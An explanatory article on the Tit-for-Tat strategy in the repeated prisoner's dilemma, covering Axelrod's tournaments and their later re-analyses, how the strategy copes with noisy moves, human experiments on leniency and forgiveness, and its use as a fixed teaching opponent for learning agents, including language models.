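# Tit-for-Tat as a Teaching Opponent in Repeated Games

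## What is Tit-for-Tat, and how did it become a benchmark?

Tit-for-Tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can gain by betraying the other in any single round, but both do better in the long run if they cooperate. A player using Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move in every later round. The strategy became famous around 1980 by winning two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who described them in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Psychologists, economists, biologists and computer scientists have used it as a benchmark ever since. Some machine learning researchers also train agents by having them play against it, because they think this is a good way to teach cooperation.

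### The game

In each round, the two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Two sets of payoff values recur in the research on Tit-for-Tat.

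| Player's move | Other player's move | Payoff | Axelrod payoffs | 4/3/1/0 payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T | 5 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | P | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S | 0 | 0 |

Most later work has kept the 5/3/1/0 payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used 4/3/1/0 when they trained a language model against Tit-for-Tat. The two sets differ only in T, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, which is two points more than the payoff for mutual cooperation in Axelrod's set and one point more in the 2024 paper.

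Defecting is the better choice in a single round under either set of payoffs. It earns 5 (or 4) instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Both players therefore defect and earn 1 point each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Axelrod's definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, so that players can't escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round under the Axelrod payoffs and 2 under the others, less than the 3 for steady cooperation.

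When the same two players meet repeatedly, each player's move can influence what the other does later. But repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly 200 rounds. In round 200 there are no later moves to influence, so both defect. Nothing in round 199 can then change round 200, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning depends on the players knowing which round will be the last.

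The discount factor, *w*, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can represent impatience, the chance that the game stops before the next round, or both. One point in every round is worth a total of 1 + *w* + *w*² + … = 1/(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation under the Axelrod payoffs is worth 30 points and endless mutual defection 10. At *w* = 0, only the current round counts, as in the single-round game.

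From this Axelrod derived that if the discount factor is high enough, no strategy is best against all opponents. Against a player who always defects, the best response is to defect. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, cooperating throughout is worth 30 points at a discount factor of 0.9, while defecting throughout is worth 14 (5 for the first round and 9 for the rest). At a discount factor of 0.1, defecting is better, with about 5.1 points compared with 3.3 for cooperating.

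### Tit-for-Tat and the strategies around it

Most of the strategies that researchers compare with Tit-for-Tat are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The outcomes are usually ordered CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* puts the opening move in front as a fifth number, so AllC, the strategy that always cooperates, is written (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

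| Strategy | In words | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | Copy the other player's last move | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AllC | Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AllD | Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | Tit-for-Tat, but forgive a defection with fixed probability *g* | C | 1 | *g* | 1 | *g* |
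| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat the last move after T or R, change it after P or S | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As long as nobody makes a move by mistake, Tit-for-Tat differs from Grim in only one case. After a round in which it defected and the other player cooperated, Tit-for-Tat goes back to cooperating, while Grim keeps defecting. Win-stay, lose-shift also keeps defecting then, because it has just earned the temptation payoff T, and it returns to cooperation only after both players have defected.

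Six rounds are enough to show how Tit-for-Tat plays. The upper half of the next table shows it against AllD, and the lower half shows it against a player who defects only in round 3.

| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total, Axelrod payoffs | Total, 4/3/1/0 payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | D | D | D | D | D | D | 10 | 9 |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | D | D | D | D | D | 5 | 5 |
| One-time defector | C | C | D | C | C | C | 17 | 16 |
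| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | 17 | 16 |

AllD gains from Tit-for-Tat only in round 1, and after that both players collect the punishment payoff. The one-time defector scores 5 points in round 3 and 0 in round 4, when Tit-for-Tat retaliates, and cooperation resumes in round 5. Either strategy would have earned 18 points by cooperating throughout.

### Two tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists to send him programs that would play the repeated game, because he wanted to find out how to play it well. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. He added a program called RANDOM, which cooperated half the time, and had each program play 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. He ran the whole round robin five times to get more stable averages. The entrants knew in advance how many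 rounds each game would last and that total points would decide the ranking.

Anatol Rapoport, of the University of Toronto, submitted Tit-for-Tat, the shortest program in the tournament. The strategy was not new. He and Albert Chammah had studied it in their 1965 book on the prisoner's dilemma, as Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015). (Amnon, a different Rapoport, also entered the tournament, with William Stein.) Most entrants knew that Tit-for-Tat had come second in a preliminary tournament, and many tried to improve on it.

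Tit-for-Tat won with an average of 504.5 points a game. The runner-up, by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, averaged 500.4. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned 600 points a game and unbroken mutual defection 200. Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, with some allowance for the last couple of rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

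Nice programs earned about 600 points from each other, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs. Two low-ranking programs had the most influence on this ranking, and the more important was Leslie Downing's. DOWNING continually estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, then chose the move with the best expected long-run payoff. Both estimates started at one half, which amounts to assuming an unresponsive opponent, so DOWNING opened every game with two defections. Tit-for-Tat immediately defected in response, and cooperated again once DOWNING did. The two estimates diverged, and DOWNING settled into cooperation. Tit-for-Tat earned 597 points a game against DOWNING, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned 601. The other six nice programs earned between 158 and 309.

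Axelrod did not present Tit-for-Tat as unbeatable even in that first tournament, and he named three programs that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Axelrod had mailed it to prospective contestants as a sample of the format. Another was DOWNING with more optimistic starting estimates.

For the second tournament, Axelrod sent out his analysis of the first and advertised in magazines for users of small computers. He received sixty-two entries from six countries, submitted by people ranging from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. The entrants all knew that Tit-for-Tat had won, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted it again. Each game had a 0.00346 chance of ending after every move, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99654, so that players would not know which round was last.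 Each pair played five games averaging 151 rounds, so unbroken cooperation was worth 453 points a game on average. Tit-for-Tat won again with 434.73 points, less than a point ahead of Danny Champion's program at 433.88.

The second tournament also included programs designed to exploit lenient ones. One, TESTER, defected on the first move, cooperated if the opponent retaliated, and otherwise went on defecting every other round. Tit for Two Tats never punishes isolated defections, so TESTER could exploit it throughout the game. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, which would have won the first tournament, but it came twenty-fourth in the second.

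Axelrod attributed the double victory to a combination of four properties, "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". He also calls the second property "provocable". A nice strategy avoids needless conflict. Prompt retaliation makes continued defection unprofitable for the other player, while forgiveness lets the two return to cooperation afterwards. Clarity lets the other player recognize the strategy and adjust to it.

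The tournaments support these explanations unevenly. The evidence for niceness is strong. In the second tournament, the correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58, and fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice. The performance of Tit for Two Tats supports provocability. Grim's result supports forgiveness, since it was the least forgiving of the eight nice programs in the first tournament and finished seventh among them. There is much less evidence for clarity, because hardly any programs were designed to work out what their opponents were doing. DOWNING was, and it is the best evidence in Axelrod's favour. Otherwise, those who found Tit-for-Tat clear were the human entrants of the second tournament, who had studied a report on it beforehand. Axelrod suggests that Tit-for-Tat succeeded partly because other programs were designed with its presence in mind.

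### How much the field and the scoring mattered

Rapoport, Seale and Colman used the scores from the first tournament to work out which program would have won under other rules. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the winner of each group going through to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-Tat reached the final most often, in 42.1% of cases, but won only 11.0% of these tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0% and Stein and Amnon Rapoport's 24.8%. When only the eight nice programs played one another, Tit-for-Tat tied for last place.

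These reversals are less damaging than they look. The two programs that overtook Tit-for-Tat each earned 600 points against it and left it with 595, which is the result of defecting in the last two rounds. After 198 rounds of cooperation, both sides have 594 points. A player who then defects twice adds 5 and 1, while Tit-for-Tat adds 0 and 1. A final among nice programs therefore depends on who defects just before a known last round, and players in the second tournament did not know which round would be the last.

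Rapoport and colleagues also counted matches won instead of points. By that measure Tit-for-Tat came last with no wins, since it can never finish a match ahead of its opponent. Across the fifteen programs, the ranking by wins had no significant correlation with the ranking by points (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was clearly negative (−0.45). Wins may not be a sensible measure, however, because AllD can never lose a match, however few points it collects, and the dilemma is interesting because both players can do well. Rapoport and colleagues also suspect that with different payoffs, such as T = 200 and S = −200, a single late defection could wipe out everything Tit-for-Tat had gained. They did not test this on the original programs, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoff matrices produced different winners.

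The original programs of the first tournament no longer exist. Bernard Grofman's entry won a re-run of that tournament on the blog Un peu de math. It plays much like Tit-for-Tat for seven rounds, then cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and with probability 2/7 otherwise.

The Fortran code of the entries to the second tournament survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got it running again for *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* and played the tournament 25,000 times. Some of the programs make random moves, so each run can come out differently, and Axelrod ran the tournament only once. Tit-for-Tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program won 31%; it behaves much like Tit-for-Tat, with added routines for getting out of mutual defection and for giving up on opponents who seem random or hostile. Champion's program,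 the original runner-up, fell to twelfth. Tit-for-Tat was therefore the most likely winner in that field, but chance could have given another program the win.

The same researchers then took 209 further strategies, most of them from the literature since 1980, and added one, two, three or four at a time to the field in every possible combination, which made almost 79 million tournaments. Tit-for-Tat won about 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These results strongly suggest that Tit-for-Tat is robust in a field where most players are still the original ones. The researchers also added the entrants from a small tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran in 2012 to test zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores. Tit-for-Tat fell to fourth, behind a generous zero-determinant strategy, Borufsen's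 program and Generous Tit-for-Tat, in that order, but only 0.022 points a round separated first from fourth.

Tit-for-Tat fell below sixteenth place when Knight and colleagues let all 272 strategies play at once. Borufsen's program, the best of the 1980 entries, came sixteenth, and most of the places above it went to strategies that computers had tuned by trial and error. Tit-for-Tat also fell below tenth place in the original field when noise gave each intended move a 1% chance of flipping to its opposite. Borufsen's program came tenth in that tournament.

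They attribute this to how friendly the second tournament was. Its programs cooperated on 75% of their moves on average, compared with 63% in the 272-strategy field, and many entrants had designed their programs to resemble Tit-for-Tat or to get along with it. A strategy that never exploits anyone gives up little when nearly everyone reciprocates, but a good deal when many players are worth exploiting.

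Larger samples of fields give similar results. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) drew random groups from 195 strategies and ran more than 45,000 tournaments of four kinds. In the kind closest to Axelrod's, Tit-for-Tat's median finish was about a third of the way down the ranking, while the best strategies had medians within the top 1 or 2%. Axelrod had concluded from his own results that players should not be envious, should not be the first to defect, should reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and should not be too clever. The published version of the later work, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), revises this advice. It still recommends not defecting first in long games and games without noise. It also keeps reciprocity, with more generosity where there is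 noise and quicker retaliation in short matches. But it finds that a winning strategy is a little envious and may well be clever, and adds that a strategy should adapt its rate of cooperation to that of the field. Tit-for-Tat adapts to each opponent by copying its moves, but it never tries to earn more than the opponent does.

The tournaments support the claim that Tit-for-Tat is very hard to beat on total points among players who are mostly willing to cooperate and who punish defection. They do not show that it is the best strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in general, and Axelrod had already proved that no such strategy exists.

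### From contestant to teacher

A tournament measures how many points Tit-for-Tat earns for itself, but someone who wants to use it for training needs to know how the other player behaves after meeting it many times. The fixed opponent, or teacher, follows a rule that never changes. The learner starts without a settled way of playing, and a training procedure adjusts its behaviour according to the payoffs it receives. Because the teacher's rule is fixed, any change in the results comes from the learner's own moves or from chance. Two learners who train against each other lose that advantage, because what each one learns goes out of date as the other changes.

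DOWNING was already a learner in this sense, and Tit-for-Tat was one of the opponents it learned from, although it started afresh in every game. The computer-tuned strategies that beat Tit-for-Tat learned from many more opponents. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained theirs against more than 170. A learner's discount factor also affects what it learns from an opponent. DOWNING aimed for a high long-run payoff, whereas a myopic learner, which has a discount factor of 0 and gets credit only for the current round, may learn something quite different from the same opponent.

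Tennant and colleagues cite two works to support their choice of Tit-for-Tat as the fixed opponent for their language model. One is a 1981 paper by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton, an earlier version of a chapter in Axelrod's book. The other is *Natural Justice* (2005) by the game theorist Ken Binmore, a surprising source because Binmore has written sceptically about Tit-for-Tat. The book's theory, which he summarised in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), is that human ancestors evolved norms of fairness as a way of settling on one of the many efficient equilibria of a repeated game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. In a review of Axelrod's work, Binmore credits him as a pioneer but declines to endorse "his claims for the strategy TIT-FOR-TAT" and calls the enthusiasm for it a "bubble".

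Tennant and colleagues describe Tit-for-Tat as "simultaneously forgiving, defensive and interpretable". These properties are close to three of Axelrod's four, with "defensive" in place of retaliatory and "interpretable" in place of clear. They write that Tit-for-Tat may therefore be a good teacher for a language model learning to understand retaliation, reciprocity and cooperation.

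## In what sense is Tit-for-Tat forgiving?

Tit-for-Tat is forgiving in the sense that it goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player cooperates, no matter how many times that player defected before. This is because it responds only to the other player's last move.

People also call a player forgiving for being slow to punish. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) use "leniency" for letting a first defection pass and "forgiveness" for returning to cooperation after punishing a defection. In these terms Tit-for-Tat is forgiving but not lenient, because it answers every defection with one of its own.

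The next table lists five strategies, roughly from most to least tolerant. The first two columns of results assume that the other player otherwise cooperates.

| Strategy | Defections in answer to one defection | Defections in answer to two in a row | Against a player who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 0 | 0 | Cooperates in every round |
| Generous Tit-for-Tat, *g* = 1/3 | 0.67 on average | 1.33 on average | Cooperates in a third of rounds |
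| Tit for Two Tats | 0 | 1 | Cooperates in the first two rounds only |
| Tit-for-Tat | 1 | 2 | Cooperates in the first round only |
| Grim | All remaining rounds | All remaining rounds | Cooperates in the first round only |

Whether Generous Tit-for-Tat or Tit for Two Tats is more forgiving depends on the opponent. Tit for Two Tats is more tolerant of isolated defections, but it stops cooperating with a persistent defector, while Generous Tit-for-Tat still cooperates some of the time.

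### What one mistake does

Two Tit-for-Tat players who never make mistakes always cooperate, so they have nothing to forgive. But suppose player A means to cooperate in round 3 and defects by accident.

| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D |
| B | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

In round 4, B copies A's accidental defection while A copies B's cooperation, and they swap roles every round after that. Each player alternates between T and S, averaging (T + S)/2, the same 2.5 or 2 points a round as players who take turns exploiting each other. Both players are forgiving throughout, since each cooperates in the round after the other does, but they no longer cooperate in the same round.

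Either player could end this echo by cooperating once after the other defects. A patient player would gain from doing so, because mutual cooperation earns 3 points a round, while the echo averages 2.5. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses this to show that Tit-for-Tat is not evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes. In a population of Tit-for-Tat players, a newcomer who cooperates instead of retaliating during an echo does better than one who follows Tit-for-Tat.

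During an echo, one player is due to cooperate and the other to defect, and another mistake can make things better or worse. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both cooperate and the echo ends. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until another mistake starts a new echo.

The long-run average follows from this. Say that each move has the same small chance *e* of flipping to its opposite. A mistake by either player ends a spell of mutual cooperation, so such a spell ends with a chance of about 2*e* per round, and the same is true of mutual defection. An echo turns into mutual cooperation with a chance of only about *e* per round, and into mutual defection with the same chance. For the flows in and out to balance, the players must spend twice as long in echoes as in mutual cooperation, and twice as long in echoes as in mutual defection. The shares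 are therefore one half, one quarter and one quarter. Echoes divide equally between the two one-sided outcomes, so all four outcomes are equally common and the average payoff is

(R + S + T + P)/4.

That is 2.25 under the Axelrod payoffs and 2 under the others. Two players who tossed coins would earn exactly as much.

The error rate *e* does not appear in this average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, accordingly found that Tit-for-Tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". The error rate determines how long the decline takes. The chance that a Tit-for-Tat player cooperates with another in round *n* is ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this chance is 91% in round 10, 75% in round 34 and 57% in round 100. Occasional mistakes therefore do little harm in a game of ten rounds but a great deal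 in one of several hundred.

### How much forgiveness a player can afford

Generous Tit-for-Tat ends the echo of retaliation by forgiving each defection with probability *g*. Between two such players, each defection provokes another with probability 1 − *g*, so one mistake leads to (1 − *g*)/*g* further defections on average, which is nine when *g* is 0.1 and two when *g* is 1/3. With an error rate of 1%, two players who forgive a third of defections average 2.97 points a round in the long run under the Axelrod payoffs, compared with 2.25 for two Tit-for-Tat players.

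A player who forgives too much invites exploitation, and there are two ways to exploit one. The other player can defect now and then. Each such defection gains T − R at once, and with probability 1 − *g* it brings a retaliation that costs R − S in the next round. This doesn't pay as long as *g* is below 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). The other player can also defect all the time, which earns T in a share *g* of rounds and P in the rest. This earns less than R as long as *g* is below (R − P)/(T − P). The limit on forgiveness is the smaller of the two:

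*g* = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* credits this formula to Molander. Under the Axelrod payoffs, the two terms are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs, they are 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and 2/3, so the limit is 2/3. The second set allows twice as much forgiveness because exploiting a cooperator gains one point instead of two.

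The formula assumes a very patient opponent. Retaliation comes a round after the defection, so an opponent who discounts the future gives it less weight. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limits fall to about 0.26 and 0.63.

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested whether evolution would arrive at this level of forgiveness. They simulated a population of 100 random strategies, each consisting of one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and another after the other player defects. Strategies with higher payoffs became more common from one generation to the next. Szabó and Fáth ran a version with 225 evenly spaced strategies, none of which was ever certain to cooperate or defect. Strategies close to AllD took over first, by exploiting the most cooperative ones. Once those were gone, the defectors earned little more than P from each other, and the few strategies close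 to Tit-for-Tat displaced them by cooperating among themselves. A strategy that forgave 8% of defections then replaced Tit-for-Tat, followed by one that forgave 15%, and so on until the level of forgiveness was around a third.

In that simulation Tit-for-Tat was good at getting cooperation started among defectors, and more forgiving strategies were better at keeping it going.

### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

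Two other repairs do not rely on chance. The next table shows how each deals with the same mistake by player A in round 3, with A's move written first.

| Both players use | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Contrite Tit-for-Tat | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC |

Contrite Tit-for-Tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, keeps track of who is at fault. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and gets back into good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing who defects against one in bad standing stays in good standing. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. In the example, A's mistake puts A in bad standing. In round 4, B retaliates while A cooperates. Both are then in good standing, and they cooperate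 from round 5 on.

Contrition ends only the echoes that begin with the contrite player's own mistakes. If an ordinary Tit-for-Tat player defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, the other copies the retaliation, and the echo goes on. Contrition also fails when a player misreads a move. Boerlijst and colleagues work through a case in which one of two contrite players wrongly believes that the other has defected. That player retaliates, thinking it justified, but the other sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Because they never agree on who is at fault, they end up taking turns defecting, and each averages (T + S)/2, the same as ordinary Tit-for-Tat players in an echo.

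Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis to compare ways of repairing Tit-for-Tat for noisy games. Generous Tit-for-Tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and Contrite Tit-for-Tat was even better when they had.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a mistake through one round of mutual defection. If A defects by mistake, A earns T and keeps defecting, while B earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation. This also works when a player misreads a move. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that the strategy did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolution with mutation and selection. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in a review of theory and experiments on people, write that Tit-for-Tat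 often plays only a brief role in such simulations before win-stay, lose-shift takes over.

Win-stay, lose-shift is not forgiving in the way Tit-for-Tat is, however, because the other player cannot restore mutual cooperation by cooperating. It is also weak against deliberate defection. A player who defects against it for two rounds and then returns to cooperation earns T + P over those rounds, compared with 2R for cooperating. Under the Axelrod payoffs both come to 6 points, so the player loses nothing by defecting, and any discounting makes defection profitable. Under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs the defector gets 5 points instead of 6, and defection is unprofitable if the discount factor is above 0.5.

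### How forgiving people are

Fudenberg and colleagues studied how people play when chance sometimes reverses their moves. They had 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a new partner for each game. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8 units, depending on the treatment. In most treatments, each move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Participants knew this error rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one.

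The researchers measured leniency as how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection. To measure forgiveness, they took players who had begun by cooperating, had suffered a defection and had then defected in the previous round, and calculated how often they went back to cooperating. This is a stricter test than Tit-for-Tat's kind of forgiveness, because it includes cases where the partner has not cooperated in the meantime. The researchers also estimated which of a set of strategies best fitted each group's moves. The table gives results from the last four games of each session, for the treatments in which cooperation was worth most (8 units for a cost of 2).

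| | No errors | 1/16 of moves flip | 1/8 of moves flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Forgiveness | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share using Tit-for-Tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| Estimated share using lenient strategies | 40% | 82% | 63% |

People became much more lenient and forgiving once they knew that a defection might be an accident. Many said afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to error. The most common cooperative strategies under noise were Tit for Two Tats, Tit for Three Tats and versions of Grim that wait for two or three bad rounds before defecting permanently. People showed no sign of using win-stay, lose-shift when one in eight moves was flipped, even in the treatment where theory favoured it. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people find it counterintuitive to restore cooperation only after both sides have defected.

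Forgiveness also depended on how much cooperation benefited the partner relative to its cost. With an error rate of 1/8, the forgiveness rate was 18% when the benefit was twice the cost and about 33% when it was 2.5 or 4 times the cost.

Tit-for-Tat earned only slightly less than the lenient strategies in this experiment. With the highest benefit, the researchers calculated that it would earn 29.0 units a game against the mix of strategies people used, compared with 29.7 for Tit for Two Tats and 21.0 for AllD. Eight rounds leave little time for an echo of retaliation to reduce earnings, and many partners were lenient enough to stop one. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people are lenient under noise than that leniency earns much more in short games. FORRT's replication database lists one attempt to repeat *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016,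 as successful, meaning that it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

Hardly anyone exploited this leniency. Alternating between defection and cooperation exploits Tit for Two Tats, but at most an estimated 1% of players did this. Strategies that open with a defection and then play leniently would have earned 0.2% more than the best cooperative strategy when the benefit of cooperation was highest, and about 5% more when the benefit was twice the cost, but the researchers found almost nobody using them. A learning algorithm that tries every option many times may be more likely to exploit leniency than students who play for an hour and a half.

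### What a teacher gives up by forgiving

Some evidence suggests that people find it harder to keep cooperating under strict reciprocity when moves can go wrong. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that such noise lowered people's cooperation with a partner who played Tit-for-Tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect.

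But a teacher that forgives more also punishes deliberate defection less, since it cannot tell it from an accident. The next table shows both effects for a teacher that plays Generous Tit-for-Tat. The second column gives the average number of further defections after one mistake if the learner uses the same strategy as the teacher. The other columns give the learner's long-run average payoff per round if it always defects or defects every other round. Steady cooperation earns 3 per round under either set of payoffs.

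| Forgiveness *g* | Further defections after a mistake | Always defect, Axelrod payoffs | Alternate, Axelrod payoffs | Always defect, 4/3/1/0 payoffs | Alternate, 4/3/1/0 payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Tit-for-Tat) | No end | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.40 | 2.65 | 1.30 | 2.15 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3.67 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 (AllC) | 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |

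When a teacher's generosity is at the formula's limit, a patient learner earns as much by defecting in at least one of these two ways as by cooperating. A teacher therefore has to stay well below the limit to give the learner a clear reason to cooperate. Of the strategies in the table, Tit-for-Tat gives the clearest reason.

Tit-for-Tat's tendency to echo a single defection back and forth matters less in a teacher than in a contestant. If the teacher makes no mistakes, an echo can start only if the learner retaliates. A learner that defects once, by accident or while exploring at random, loses only one round to retaliation if it then goes on cooperating. The echo becomes a problem when the learner has learned to play like Tit-for-Tat, or when the teacher can make mistakes. In those cases, occasional forgiveness can end the echo while only slightly weakening the incentive to cooperate. Under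 the 4/3/1/0 payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, a teacher that forgave one defection in ten would leave a patient learner 0.85 points a round worse off for alternating than for cooperating, compared with 1 point under strict Tit-for-Tat.

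## In what sense is it defensive?

No opponent can finish a match more than T − S points ahead of Tit-for-Tat, however long the match lasts. T − S is the lead a player gains by defecting once while the other cooperates, which is 5 points under the Axelrod payoffs and 4 under the 4/3/1/0 payoffs.

### Counting defections

Two players who make the same move in a round earn the same payoff. If only one defects, the defector gains T − S on the other. The gap between their totals therefore depends only on how often each has defected:

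opponent's lead = (T − S) × (opponent's defections − Tit-for-Tat's defections).

After *n* rounds, Tit-for-Tat has defected exactly as often as the opponent had after *n* − 1 rounds, so their defection counts can differ only by the opponent's latest move. The opponent leads by T − S if it defected in round *n*, and otherwise the scores are level.

Over 100 rounds under the Axelrod payoffs, AllD earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Tit-for-Tat earns 0 in the first round and 99 over the rest. After 1,000 rounds the scores are 1,004 and 999.

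The next table compares Tit-for-Tat with other strategies over 100 rounds. The last column is for an opponent who defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones. The figures for Generous Tit-for-Tat are averages.

| Strategy | Its score against AllD | AllD's score | AllD's lead | Lead of a player who defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllC | 0 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 50 | 300 | 250 | 0 |
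| Generous Tit-for-Tat, *g* = 1/3 | 66 | 236 | 170 | 83 |
| Tit for Two Tats | 98 | 108 | 10 | 250 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 99 | 104 | 5 | 0 |
| Grim | 99 | 104 | 5 | −245 |
| AllD | 100 | 100 | 0 | −250 |

Tit for Two Tats is almost as safe as Tit-for-Tat against AllD but loses heavily to the alternating player, while win-stay, lose-shift is weak against AllD instead. Only the last three strategies limit their losses against each opponent to at most one round's exploitation.

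The same count shows that the opponent's lead is never negative, so Tit-for-Tat never won a match in Axelrod's tournaments, though it won the tournaments on total points. Grim and AllD can finish far ahead because they keep defecting against a player who has returned to cooperation.

A version of Tit-for-Tat that opened with a defection could never fall behind its opponent, and it would finish T − S ahead of any opponent that cooperated in the last round. But two such players would defect against each other in every round.

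### Other games in which copying is safe

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) worked out which other games give Tit-for-Tat this protection in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*. They call a strategy essentially unbeatable if no opponent can ever build up a total lead larger than the biggest lead possible in a single round, even if the opponent is infinitely patient and knows exactly which strategy it faces. Among symmetric two-player games, Tit-for-Tat is essentially unbeatable in all exact potential games and no others. In an exact potential game, when either player switches moves, a single function of the two moves changes by the amount that player gains or loses.

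The proof generalises the counting argument. In these games, one player's lead in a round equals *f*(own move) − *f*(other's move) for some function *f*. In the prisoner's dilemma, *f* is T − S for defection and 0 for cooperation. Because Tit-for-Tat copies the opponent's previous move, each of its terms after the first cancels the opponent's term from the round before. The opponent's total lead is therefore *f*(opponent's last move) − *f*(Tit-for-Tat's first move), which cannot exceed the largest one-round lead.

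Every symmetric game with two players and two moves qualifies, as do standard models of public goods, shared resources and two firms competing over how much to produce. One of the paper's examples is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. A player who goes straight while the opponent swerves scores 4 to the opponent's 1, a lead of 3. To do this to Tit-for-Tat again, the player must first swerve while Tit-for-Tat goes straight, which levels the scores.

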